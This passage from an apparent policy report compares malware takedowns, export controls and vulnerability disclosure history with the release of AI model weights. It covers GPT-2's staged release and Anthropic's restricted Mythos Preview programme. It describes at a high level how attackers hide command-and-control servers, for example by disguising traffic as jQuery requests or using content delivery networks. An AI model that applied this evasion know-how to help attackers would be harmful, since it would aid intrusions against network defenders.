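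These counts also include servers that belong to licensed testers. A Beacon normally carries a number that identifies the customer, and in pirated copies this number is often missing or widely shared. But attackers can change the number, and Recorded Future's *2022 Adversary Infrastructure Report* (2022) says it is difficult to estimate how much Cobalt Strike use is legitimate.

### The takedowns of 2023 and 2024

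On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group that shares threat information among healthcare organisations, to disrupt servers running cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. Their case rested partly on copyright, because the attackers were using altered versions of Fortra's and Microsoft's code. The order let them ask internet providers to take the servers offline, even though nobody knew exactly who the attackers were.

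The effect was brief, and the number of Cobalt Strike servers returned to its previous range within a few weeks, according to Recorded Future's *2023 Adversary Infrastructure Report* (2024). The order covered only specific addresses and domain names, so the attackers could rent new ones.

An operation against the QakBot malware that August went further, with the FBI using QakBot's own command system to disable it on infected computers. The network collapsed almost at once, but its operators reportedly turned to other malware, and QakBot reappeared on a small scale in December.

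The National Crime Agency led the next action against Cobalt Strike, with police from six other countries and support from Europol. After more than two and a half years of preparation, they flagged 690 IP addresses at 129 internet providers in 27 countries during one week in June 2024. By the end of the week, 593 were offline.

That is a high success rate, but attackers were using many more servers. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks malicious servers, had counted 3,348 for Cobalt Strike in the first half of the year. The count rose to 3,737 in the six months after the operation, according to its *Botnet Threat Update Jul* (2025).

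Fortra also took routine steps against pirated copies. It sent hosting providers repeated notices until a copy disappeared, then watched for its return. It got cracked copies removed from file-sharing sites and changed the software to block known ways of cracking it. Fortra and its partners seized more than 200 malicious domains. In early 2025, the company announced that the number of unauthorised copies "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80 per cent in two years (Fortra, 2025).

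### What the 80 per cent measures

Fortra did not explain how it had counted. Its announcement is hard to reconcile with the 65 per cent rise that Recorded Future reported for 2024, which was part of the same two-year period. Spamhaus found a decline of only about a third between the second half of 2023 and the second half of 2024.

One possible explanation is that the companies counted over different periods. Fortra said that the average time from detecting a server to shutting it down had fallen to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. If attackers start 100 servers a week, about 800 are running at any moment when each lasts eight weeks, but fewer than 200 when each lasts less than two. The number running at any moment would therefore fall by more than three-quarters, but a count of all the servers seen during the year, which is closer to what Recorded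 Future publishes, would not fall.

Eight weeks is a realistic starting point, since Recorded Future's *Adversary Infrastructure Report 2020* found that command-and-control servers of all kinds lasted 54.8 days on average. If shorter server lifetimes explain the difference, Fortra achieved something useful, because attackers who lose a server early have less time to steal data or spread ransomware. But it would not mean that 80 per cent fewer criminals had the tool.

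Attackers may also have become better at hiding. Cobalt Strike lets its users disguise Beacon's traffic, and in 2025 about half of the servers that did so made it look like requests for jQuery, code that millions of legitimate websites use. Others sat behind large content delivery networks, which conceal a server's real address. A crackdown gives attackers more reason to hide, so the number of servers detected could fall faster than the number in use.

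### Sliver and other substitutes

Attackers who gave up Cobalt Strike could switch to Sliver, a free, open-source framework that does much the same job. Recorded Future found only 27 Sliver servers in 2020. The table gives later counts from four Spamhaus reports: the one already mentioned, *Botnet Threat Update Jan* (2024), *Botnet Threat Update Jul* (2026) and *Botnet Threat Update Jan* (2026).

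| Period | Cobalt Strike servers | Sliver servers |
|---|---|---|
| July to December 2023 | 5,628 | 800 |
| January to June 2024 | 3,348 | 665 |
| July to December 2024 | 3,737 | 495 |
| January to June 2025 | 4,107 | 1,177 |
| July to December 2025 | 3,451 | 1,904 |
| January to June 2026 | 1,110 | 3,008 |

In the first half of 2026 the number of Cobalt Strike servers fell by 2,341, while the number of Sliver servers rose by 1,104. Even if every additional Sliver server replaced a Cobalt Strike one, that would explain slightly less than half of the decline. Spamhaus did not determine whether takedowns, a change of tactics or both caused it. Part of the decline was general, since the number of malicious servers of all kinds fell by 30 per cent.

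Figures for a single period can also be misleading. Censys' *Recap of a Suspicious Surge in Cobalt Strike* describes a sharp, short-lived increase in December 2025 that came from the networks of one recently established organisation. Over the table's whole period, the combined number of servers for the two tools fell by about 36 per cent, from 6,428 to 4,118. This suggests that the pressure on Cobalt Strike did more than move attackers to Sliver, although some may have chosen tools that Spamhaus does not detect.

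It is unclear when the switch to Sliver began. Spamhaus counted fewer Sliver servers in 2024 than in late 2023, while Recorded Future detected significantly more. Recorded Future thought the increase was probably due in part to the attention on Cobalt Strike and to Sliver being free.

It also saw a rise in Brute Ratel, another commercial tool that had leaked to criminals, with a cracked version spreading on their forums in 2022. Cobalt Strike was still among the ten most prominent malware families in the first half of 2026, according to Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026).

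### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

Governments have also tried to restrict the sale of such tools. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, about forty countries coordinate their export controls on weapons and on goods with both civil and military uses. In December 2013 they added controls related to "intrusion software", after European companies sold spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents.

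Under the definition, intrusion software had to evade monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections, and it also had to extract or alter data or make a program run instructions from outside. The members controlled products for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, as well as the "technology" for developing it. They did not control the software itself, so travellers with an infected laptop did not need an export licence. A commercial command-and-control server fits the description of a controlled product well. Software in the public domain was exempt, so Metasploit's free version was not affected.

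Security researchers objected most strongly to the control on technology, which could include written explanations. Many exploits meet the definition of intrusion software, so an American who found a flaw in a German product might have needed a licence to send its maker the details. A company might have needed one to discuss a flaw with its own foreign employees.

The US Commerce Department proposed rules along these lines in May 2015 and received hundreds of comments, most of them critical. That autumn, Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a Tokyo contest where researchers demonstrated new flaws for prizes, because it found the export rules too complicated to comply with.

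The department dropped its proposal, and the United States asked the other members to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted information that people exchange to report a vulnerability or respond to an attack. They also narrowed the phrase about operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control". American controls took effect in 2022, with an exception that allows most sales to most countries. The exception does not apply if the seller knows that the buyer will break into systems without permission.

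Export controls of this kind can restrain a known company. In 2016 Italy revoked the general export licence of Hacking Team, a Milan spyware maker, which then needed permission for individual sales outside the European Union. But the controls could do little about cracked copies of Cobalt Strike, because people who distribute pirated software do not apply for licences. The 2013 wording of these controls took four years to correct, so officials drafting export rules for weights should exempt outside testers and incident responders from the start.

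### Which of these methods would work on weights

Model weights have leaked from restricted distribution before. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a compressed version of a Mistral model. Arthur Mensch said the copy contained a watermark. Such a hidden mark can help a developer trace a leak, but it does not stop anyone from using the file.

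Fortra relied on copyright in court, but copyright may protect model weights less well. American copyright law protects works by human authors, and an automatic process sets a model's weights. A developer could also sue over the theft of a trade secret, but that claim is of little use against unknown people who download the file later. A developer that publishes the weights itself may give up most of its claims. OpenAI, for example, released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy and modify it. If a licence does forbid misuse, the developer can enforce those terms only against people it can identify.

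Meta sent takedown notices to some hosting sites, but by then people were passing LLaMA directly between their own computers.

Cloud providers are more promising for the largest models, which need expensive processors that many attackers would have to rent. A provider could check who its customers are and close an account after a complaint. Finding out which model a customer runs is harder and may require inspecting private work. Some companies run open models for their customers and charge by use. These companies handle the requests, so they could filter them or report abuse.

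Some hosting providers won't cooperate. Stark Industries had the second-highest number of new malicious servers of any network in the first half of 2026. Spamhaus describes it as a "bulletproof" host, meaning one that shields its criminal customers from complaints. Cobalt Strike can run on ordinary servers, but far fewer bulletproof hosts are likely to have the processors needed for a frontier model. Action by hosting providers would not affect small models, because people can run them at home.

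The biggest difference between Cobalt Strike and model weights is in the network traffic they create. Beacon has to contact a server, which is how investigators found the pirated copies. A model that someone runs privately does not need to contact any server its maker could find. An AI agent that breaks into a network will usually need a channel to the computers it controls, perhaps through Sliver, and investigators can find and close that channel. Closing it would interrupt the attack, but the attacker would still have the model. A person who uses the model to write fraudulent emails or plan a laboratory procedure creates no such channel.

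### Theft before release and action afterwards

Fortra's customers ran Cobalt Strike on their own machines, so one careless or dishonest customer was enough for a copy to leak. A thief who wants a hosted model's weights has to get into the systems of the developer or its cloud provider, or bribe an employee. The Cobalt Strike leak therefore does not show that keeping weights closed is pointless. Developers who give the weights to selected customers, as Mistral did, face more of the risk that Fortra faced.

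If thieves got the weights, the developer would have a harder task than Fortra had. Police in seven countries and several large companies needed years to reduce the use of Cobalt Strike, even though anyone could scan for its servers. With stolen weights, most of that effort would have no target. The case is therefore a stronger argument for protecting closed weights against theft than for relying on takedowns later.

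A theft also matters less when good alternatives exist. Criminals who lost access to Cobalt Strike could switch to Sliver, a free tool, which limited the benefit of any takedown. A stolen model well ahead of every open one would have no such substitute, so tracking down copies would be more worthwhile, at least until open models caught up.

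## Full disclosure of software vulnerabilities

A researcher who finds a software vulnerability can keep it secret, tell only the software's maker, or publish the details at once, whether or not a patch exists. Security professionals call the last option full disclosure.

People who publish AI models have borrowed arguments from full disclosure since at least 2019. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of Grover, a model that a University of Washington team built to write fake news. Rowan Zellers, one of its developers, argued that malicious actors could easily build their own, that defenders needed to study the attack, and that secrecy is poor protection. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, compared publishing his team's language model to information security research. But by 2019 most security researchers no longer routinely practised full disclosure, and instead gave the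 software's maker time to prepare a patch before publishing a vulnerability.

### From secrecy to deadlines

In November 1988 a self-copying program called the Morris worm disabled thousands of computers on the internet. The US government then funded the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which passed reports of flaws to software makers and kept the details confidential until a patch was ready, without setting a deadline. Researchers complained that some companies ignored reports, dismissed the flaws as theoretical or threatened to sue.

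From 1993, many researchers posted their findings on Bugtraq, a public mailing list, often with exploit code. Companies found these posts much harder to ignore than private letters because their customers could read them too. The posts also let administrators protect themselves before a patch existed, for example by switching off the faulty feature.

Attackers also read the vulnerability details posted on Bugtraq. In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called full disclosure "information anarchy" and blamed it for a series of damaging worms. One of them, Code Red, infected more than 350,000 servers that July. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw a month earlier, so slow installation was also to blame.

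Deadlines became the compromise. In October 2000 CERT/CC announced that it would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not the maker had a patch. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, set a 90-day deadline when it started in 2014. It can add a short grace period if a patch is nearly ready, and it allows far less time if attackers are already using the flaw. Since 2021 it has usually waited 30 days after a timely patch before publishing the details, so that users have time to install the patch.

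Coordinated disclosure keeps full disclosure as a threat, and software makers seem to take the threat seriously. Google's Project Zero reported 376 flaws under its standard deadline between 2019 and 2021. By early 2022 the makers had fixed 351 of them, declined to fix 14 and left 11 open. The average time to a fix fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021, when makers missed both the deadline and the grace period for only one flaw. These figures have no comparison group, and companies may hurry more for Google than for an unknown researcher.

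### Effects on patches and attacks

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) provides better evidence on patching. It uses records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus to compare vendors whose flaws were already public with vendors whose flaws were still secret. On any given day, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. Open-source vendors released patches faster than others, and severe flaws were patched sooner. Researchers don't choose at random which flaws to publish, so disclosure may not explain the whole difference, but the difference is large and fits the reason Bugtraq's users gave for publishing.

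Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, counted attacks on honeypots, decoy computers that record what intruders do. On average, flaws that were public and patched attracted more attacks than flaws that were secret or still unpatched. A patch for a previously unknown flaw caused a sudden rise in attacks, followed by a gradual decline. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find what changed, so releasing a patch also discloses the flaw. Coordinated disclosure ensures that a patch is available when a flaw becomes public, but attackers can still exploit the flaw before users install the patch.

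Ransbotham and Mitra (2011) studied attacks on real targets in *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, using security alerts from 960 clients of an American security company. When researchers had disclosed a flaw immediately, attacks began sooner and reached slightly more clients, but the total number of attacks was slightly lower. In a later version, published in 2015, Ransbotham and Mitra found no effect on the total, but they found that full disclosure did more harm in periods when many flaws became public at once, perhaps because defenders were already overstretched.

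Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software for files that analysts later identified as malicious. This uncovered attacks that nobody had recognised at the time. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before the flaws became public, for an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose as much as 100,000-fold.

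That last figure is a maximum, and the 18 flaws are unusual because attackers knew about them before publication. A few careful spies may also do more damage before publication than thousands of clumsy attempts do afterwards. The study still gives each side of the old dispute some support, because secrecy had left victims exposed for most of a year and publication gave the same attack to many more attackers.

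Together, the studies support putting pressure on software makers more than publishing vulnerabilities immediately. Kenna Security found that attacks came an average of 98 days earlier when an exploit appeared before the patch, which is consistent with this conclusion.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Secrecy protects users only as long as attackers don't know about the flaw. If criminals will probably find it next month, keeping it quiet for a year mostly benefits them. The rate of rediscovery therefore measures how likely attackers are to learn of a flaw without disclosure, and researchers' estimates of that rate differ widely.

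If a program has a limited number of flaws, people should find fewer as the supply runs down. Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, examined when flaws were found in four operating systems and saw no clear decline in the rate of discovery. One explanation is that the supply is so large that two people rarely find the same flaw, in which case fixing one hardly reduces the number left for attackers. If so, much of the effort spent on finding and publishing flaws might not be worthwhile. But the rate could also have stayed level because more people were searching, or because they had better tools.

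More direct evidence comes from the RAND Corporation study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), for which Ablon and Bogart obtained records of more than 200 exploits that a private group had developed for secret use between 2002 and 2016. The underlying flaws stayed publicly unknown for an average of 6.9 years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the flaws the group held.

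Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) reported a much higher figure in *Taking Stock*. They looked for duplicate reports among more than 4,300 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. Between 15 and 20 per cent of the flaws had at least two independent discoverers within a year. For Android, the figure reached 20 per cent within 90 days.

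Much of the difference comes from the data each team had. RAND's exploits came from specialists who wanted flaws that would stay hidden, and its records included a rediscovery only if somebody made it public. They would therefore miss a foreign intelligence agency that found the same flaw and kept quiet. Herr and his colleagues studied popular products whose makers pay for reports of flaws, so many people were searching the same code, often with similar tools. The length of the period also matters. Over the full 14 years, the overlap in RAND's data was about 40 per cent.

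None of the three studies measured how often *attackers* find a flaw that a defender is keeping secret, which is the rate needed to set a disclosure policy. All three also predate AI models that can search code for flaws, so a policy based on their figures may now keep flaws secret for too long.

### The trade-off behind a deadline

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) analysed the choice of a deadline in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. In their model, a public body such as CERT/CC sets the deadline and the software's maker then decides when to release a patch. In simplified form, the public body wants to minimise

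S(T) = C(p) + L(p, T)

where T is the deadline in days, p is the day on which the maker releases the patch, C is the cost of developing it, and L is the users' losses from attacks. A faster patch costs more to develop. Losses grow with each day that passes without a patch, and they grow faster once the flaw is public.

The maker pays the full cost of a faster patch, C, but bears only part of the losses from attacks, L, through lost customers or a damaged reputation, so it tends to wait too long. Suppose that attacks cost users $10,000 a day while the flaw is secret and $100,000 a day once it is public, and that the maker bears a fifth of those losses. Extra programmers could finish the patch sooner at a cost of $5,000 for each day saved. While the flaw is secret, a day's delay costs the maker only $2,000, so it won't hire them, even though each day saved would spare its users $10,000. Publication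 would raise the maker's loss to $20,000 a day, and it would then hire them. By setting a deadline, the public body can threaten the maker with that larger loss without always having to impose it.

Arora, Telang and Xu conclude that the deadline should usually be shorter than the software maker would like. Immediate publication is often worse than setting a deadline, because the maker can't write a patch in an hour, however much pressure it is under. The more likely attackers are to find the flaw themselves, the greater the losses while it is kept secret and the weaker the case for a long deadline. The case for more time is stronger when the patch is difficult, particularly if the people writing it are already working as fast as they can.

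### PHP2Shell

Both considerations mattered in October 2026, when two flaws in PHP, a free programming language, became known as PHP2Shell. The flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade. PHP powers some 70 per cent of websites, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026).

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains how the two flaws worked. PHP limits the memory that each request to a website can use. If a request hit the limit at a particular moment, PHP could leave half-finished internal data behind and later treat it as valid. On one common type of server, an attacker could use this to run code without a password, before the website's own program had started. In the second, similar flaw, PHP could keep a reference to memory from an earlier request after a fatal error,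 and a later request might then use it.

A PHP developer had noticed signs of the first flaw in 2024, while fixing a problem found in an outside audit. Nobody had a working attack, and each proposed fix had drawbacks, such as requiring changes to many third-party extensions. The security team decided by consensus and could not agree which drawback to accept. Work stopped and restarted over months, which the PHP Foundation later called a "structural failure".

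On 11 August 2026 the security company Calif, which was auditing PHP in a programme run by OpenAI, reported a working attack. OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day, and another security company, Wiz, reported it on 24 August. Nobody had publicly shown how to exploit the fault for more than ten years, and then three teams reported it within two weeks. Calif and OpenAI were not fully independent, but the result is still far from the yearly rate of one in eighteen that RAND found.

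The maintainers made the fix their top priority and arranged for large hosting companies to receive it before the public release. *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026) describes how this plan failed. On 20 October the identification numbers of the two flaws leaked. PHP announced that a release was coming and moved it forward by a day, to 21 October. Half an hour after the announcement, Calif posted a video of the attack by mistake. The next morning Chainguard, a software distributor that had received the patch in confidence, published packages containing it more than six hours before the planned release.

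Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said he acted because attackers were already using the flaws. The foundation objected that its team had found no working public exploit. Both statements may be true, because Amazon had detected an attempted attack on 17 October (Poireault, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*). The attacker had either obtained the details or found the flaws independently. Chainguard's early packages protected its customers but also gave attackers a patch to study while other distributors were still preparing theirs.

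### The attacks that followed

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began shortly after the patches came out, and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. By the morning of 26 October, a research laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 exploitation attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. Most seem to have failed. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that a researcher at Perplexity saw 35 successful attacks, but these were on decoy servers the researcher had deliberately made easy targets. One security company withdrew its claim that PHP2Shell had been involved in an attack on a European government agency.

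Some break-ins followed, and by 29 October the security company GreyNoise had counted at least six successful uses of the flaws (Greig, 2026, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*). Another company, Dream, described a suspected Chinese campaign against servers affiliated with the US government. The attackers used PHP2Shell to run commands on a firewall, then used a separate Linux flaw to take full control. The AI-assisted campaign hit 25 servers. Palo Alto Networks, which makes the firewalls, had patched the second flaw by 25 November (Arghire, 2026, *Palo Alto Networks Patches Fragnesia Flaw Used to Root Firewalls*).

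*PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reports that more than 22 million exposed systems were potentially vulnerable, but that by 30 October attackers had not compromised any site built with WordPress, the best-known software written in PHP. Whittaker attributes this partly to months of private coordination, which got patches to the biggest hosting companies, and partly to luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit.

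The two are difficult to separate. The chief executive of Trail of Bits, a security company that had also been auditing PHP, said it had an exploit that worked on ordinary production servers, but the company did not release it. If that is true, skilled people could overcome the technical difficulty, and the lack of a good public exploit protected a great many people who were slow to update. Full disclosure in August would have removed that protection ten weeks before there was a patch.

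### Deadlines and maintainers under pressure

The PHP maintainers released a fix 71 days after Calif reported the flaw. Under CERT/CC's 45-day rule, the flaw would have become public on 25 September, before a patch was ready. Under Project Zero's 90-day rule, the maintainers could have waited until 9 November, more than three weeks after attacks began.

AI has also made partial secrecy harder to maintain. Lorenc said that after a researcher mentioned a coming PHP flaw, Chainguard's team used a frontier model to find the same bugs that night. Moussouris concludes that giving skilled people a hint already amounts to disclosure. In July 2025, Project Zero had begun a trial of announcing which product was affected within a week of each report, without saying what was wrong, so that companies that build on the product could prepare early. Such notices are riskier now than when the trial began.

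Moussouris compares the PHP2Shell case with a flaw in the internet's address system that Dan Kaminsky found in 2008. Kaminsky persuaded many companies to patch at the same time and asked other researchers not to speculate about the flaw in public. A security company accidentally published the details 13 days after the patches were released, whereas the PHP2Shell leak came before the patch. Each additional person who discovers a flaw has to agree to keep quiet, and any one of them can break the agreement.

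A shorter deadline also doesn't give a project more programmers. Between 1 July and mid-October, the PHP security team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time. AI helps them check and group the reports, but a person works on every patch. In terms of the deadline model, AI has increased the harm from keeping a vulnerability secret more than it has reduced the work of repairing one.

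The maintainers also have to decide which flaws need an emergency fix. Two days after the October release, another PHP flaw became public without a patch. The foundation judged that an attack would need "a very unlikely combination" of settings and left the fix for a routine release (Constantin, 2026, *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*). The fix was still pending on 19 November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*), so the flaw had been public and unpatched for about four weeks, an accidental case of full disclosure for users with those settings.

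A finished patch takes time to reach users. Browsers usually update themselves, but most website owners get PHP from a Linux distributor or hosting company, which has to package the new version first. Volker Dusch, who worked on the fixes, discussed this delay in an interview with Barnes, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (2026). Meanwhile, attackers can use AI to work backwards from a patch, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox for about $1,000.

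### What the fix would be for a model

Publishing a software flaw helps defenders because the software's maker can repair it, and even then the maker should normally hear about it before the public does. Someone who cites this history to support publishing model weights needs to say what the repair would be and who would make it, which depends on the kind of misuse.

If a model finds a flaw in software such as PHP, the maintainers can remove it completely with a patch. But a report like Calif's identifies the flaw and is sent to the people who can fix it. Released weights are available to everyone and don't identify any flaws, so defenders first have to run the model on their own code and separate the true findings from the false ones before they can write patches. Attackers need only one flaw that somebody hasn't patched. Releasing a model that is much better at finding flaws than anything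 else available is therefore like disclosing an unknown number of flaws in many companies' products on the same day, without saying where they are.

Rediscovery also works differently for models. Three teams could find the PHP fault in two weeks because they already had capable tools. An attacker can't find a frontier model's weights by reading code, and has to wait until another developer trains and releases an equally capable model. AISI estimates that wait at four to seven months for hacking ability, which is longer than Project Zero's deadline and about twice as long as the PHP repair took.

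Fraud cannot be patched the way software can. A bank can delay a large transfer or call the customer back on a known number, and an email provider can filter messages. These measures help, but they do not change the habits of trust that fraudsters exploit. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that warning the public to distrust what it reads or hears burdens people without solving the problem, and may make them doubt true information.

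Some developers have hoped that a released model would help detect its own output. Grover could do this, but when its makers used the detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect unless the detector could train on many of them. A fraudster with both the model and the detector could filter output the same way. Detecting fake voices on the telephone might also require a company to monitor private calls, and it would sometimes flag genuine ones. One more release may still add little harm because older models are good enough for fraud, but that argument doesn't depend on the success of software patches.

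In biology, the equivalent of a patch might be a vaccine, a drug or a way to detect an outbreak early. Researchers can sometimes produce one within a reasonable time, in which case publishing knowledge about a pathogen may help more than it harms. But there is still no vaccine for HIV after decades of work. A new vaccine also has to be tested, manufactured and distributed to millions of people, while the disease spreads on its own. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, which is closer to a central fix, but they can do this without a model's weights being public.

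Knowing how to make a weapon may also be of little use for defending against it. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of uranium enrichment in the 1960s. A centrifuge design would have helped a country build a bomb but not a better shelter. A biology model is less one-sided, because knowledge that helps someone make a weapon can also help someone design a treatment.

### Release as a prompt for defensive work

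Supporters of release can reply that defences don't appear until people feel threatened. Software makers neglected private reports until Bugtraq embarrassed them, and the 2010 patching study found that publicity still made a large difference. On this view, once a model that can break into systems is public, companies have to repair old code and governments become willing to pay for it. If release has to wait for these defences, they might never be ready.

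PHP's history supports part of this reply. The maintainers knew of a possible problem for two years and couldn't agree on a fix. They changed their priorities the day Calif showed them a working attack. But Calif did so privately, and the attack didn't have to be public to convince them. When only one maker is involved, a private demonstration can create the urgency, with a deadline in case the maker does nothing.

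The reply is stronger where there is no single maker to convince. Hundreds of thousands of organisations run neglected software, and a confidential report cannot reach them all, but news of real attacks might. They would still need patches, money and staff to respond. The PHP maintainers, for example, received many more reports in 2026 without a matching increase in people. Some defenders would also learn little from an alarm, since most banks know that criminals imitate customers, and health agencies know that somebody might try to start an epidemic.

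A developer can also warn people without releasing the weights, by publishing test results or by letting software makers use a hosted model on their own code. People may not believe the warning, though, because a company that calls its unreleased model dangerous may seem to be advertising it. Releasing the weights would let outsiders check the claim for themselves.

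## Giving defenders a head start: GPT-2 and Project Glasswing

A developer can apply the idea of coordinated disclosure to a whole model by withholding it or limiting access while others prepare. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic did it with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. The value of each delay depended on whether anyone could use the time to repair something.

### GPT-2's four releases

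In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a model trained on the text of 8 million web pages to predict the next word. OpenAI published only a small version, with 124 million weights, and withheld the full version, with 1.5 billion, along with the training data and code. It worried that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce spam and abusive posts. OpenAI called this limited release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using an older name for coordinated disclosure.

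OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences. In May it released a version with 355 million weights because it believed that many groups could already train something similar. It shared the larger versions with selected partners. The 774-million-weight version followed in August and the full model in November, nine months after the announcement. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the stages left time to study risks and benefits as the models grew.

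Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, had never worked on language models. They adapted the code of Grover, the fake-news model, and trained their own 1.5-billion-weight version of GPT-2 on computers that Google provided. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, puts the cost at about $50,000 and reports results similar to GPT-2's on most test texts. They published the weights while OpenAI was still withholding its own.

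By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion weights. Several developers, including Hugging Face, had followed OpenAI's example and kept their largest models private. But a voluntary delay ends as soon as one capable group disagrees and releases its own version, and many groups could afford the $50,000 that replication cost.

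### What anyone could have repaired in 2019

The critics also drew on computer security. Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing, while OpenAI was waiting several months. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a fast.ai post that made a case for release, pointed out that OpenAI itself was not confident in its decision.

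EFF rejected the comparison with coordinated disclosure altogether. Coordinated disclosure ends in publication, and in February OpenAI had given no publication date. There was also no software maker to warn, because the weakness was people's readiness to believe what they read. EFF argued that no finite delay would reduce the danger, which would only grow as powerful institutions built their own models. OpenAI resolved the complaint about dates by publishing the full model in November, but it never had an answer to the other objections.

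The closest equivalent to a software patch was a program that could recognise GPT-2's writing. By November OpenAI had one that caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but considered it too inaccurate to use alone. In August it had estimated that a usable detector would need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate. If 100 of every 10,000 articles on a website were machine-written, and the detector also wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the human ones, it would flag 95 machine-written articles and 495 human ones. More than four in five of the flagged articles would then be human-written.

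Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model did more to slow research on countermeasures than to slow replication. Some of that research went ahead because OpenAI had given four research groups access to the full version. When researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. OpenAI cited the small increase over the August version as a reason to release the full model. The increase over the May version was more than four times as large.

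OpenAI reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, but admitted that it could not know of every threat. The lack of observed misuse is weak evidence that the delay prevented harm, because GPT-2 was not very useful to fraudsters. The model sometimes described fires burning under water, and users usually needed several attempts to get a good passage.

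Peter Eckersley, of the non-profit Partnership on AI, called the staged release "a useful experiment" because it made researchers debate when to publish. That seems fair, but the public was probably about as easy to fool with fake text in November as in February.

### Who received Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. The company said the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people, and that other developers would soon have similar models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners that would use the model for defence, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and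 gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. It found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. It also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to give an ordinary user full control of the machine. Maintainers had patched all of these flaws before the announcement.

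OpenAI had used the language of disclosure with GPT-2 for a problem that nobody could patch, whereas in Project Glasswing Anthropic could disclose vulnerabilities in the ordinary sense, normally with a 90-day deadline. Simon Willison thought the restriction justified, as the title of Willison (2026), *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, suggests.

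### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to the company's update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them that serious. Mozilla found 271 flaws in Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

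These organisations could fix their own code. Progress was much slower in open-source software, where Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself. The model first listed possible flaws. One of six outside security firms then tried to reproduce each flaw and wrote a report. The project's maintainers, often volunteers, then had to write the patch. Anthropic also sent some findings to maintainers without an outside check.

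Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a dashboard, and Openwall (2026), a site for security professionals, preserved the earlier counts of reports and patches.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The November column includes flaws found by other Claude models. The outside firms had checked only 6,376 of the possible flaws by then and judged 94 per cent of those to be real. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes flaws somebody had already reported and flaws the maintainers do not intend to fix.

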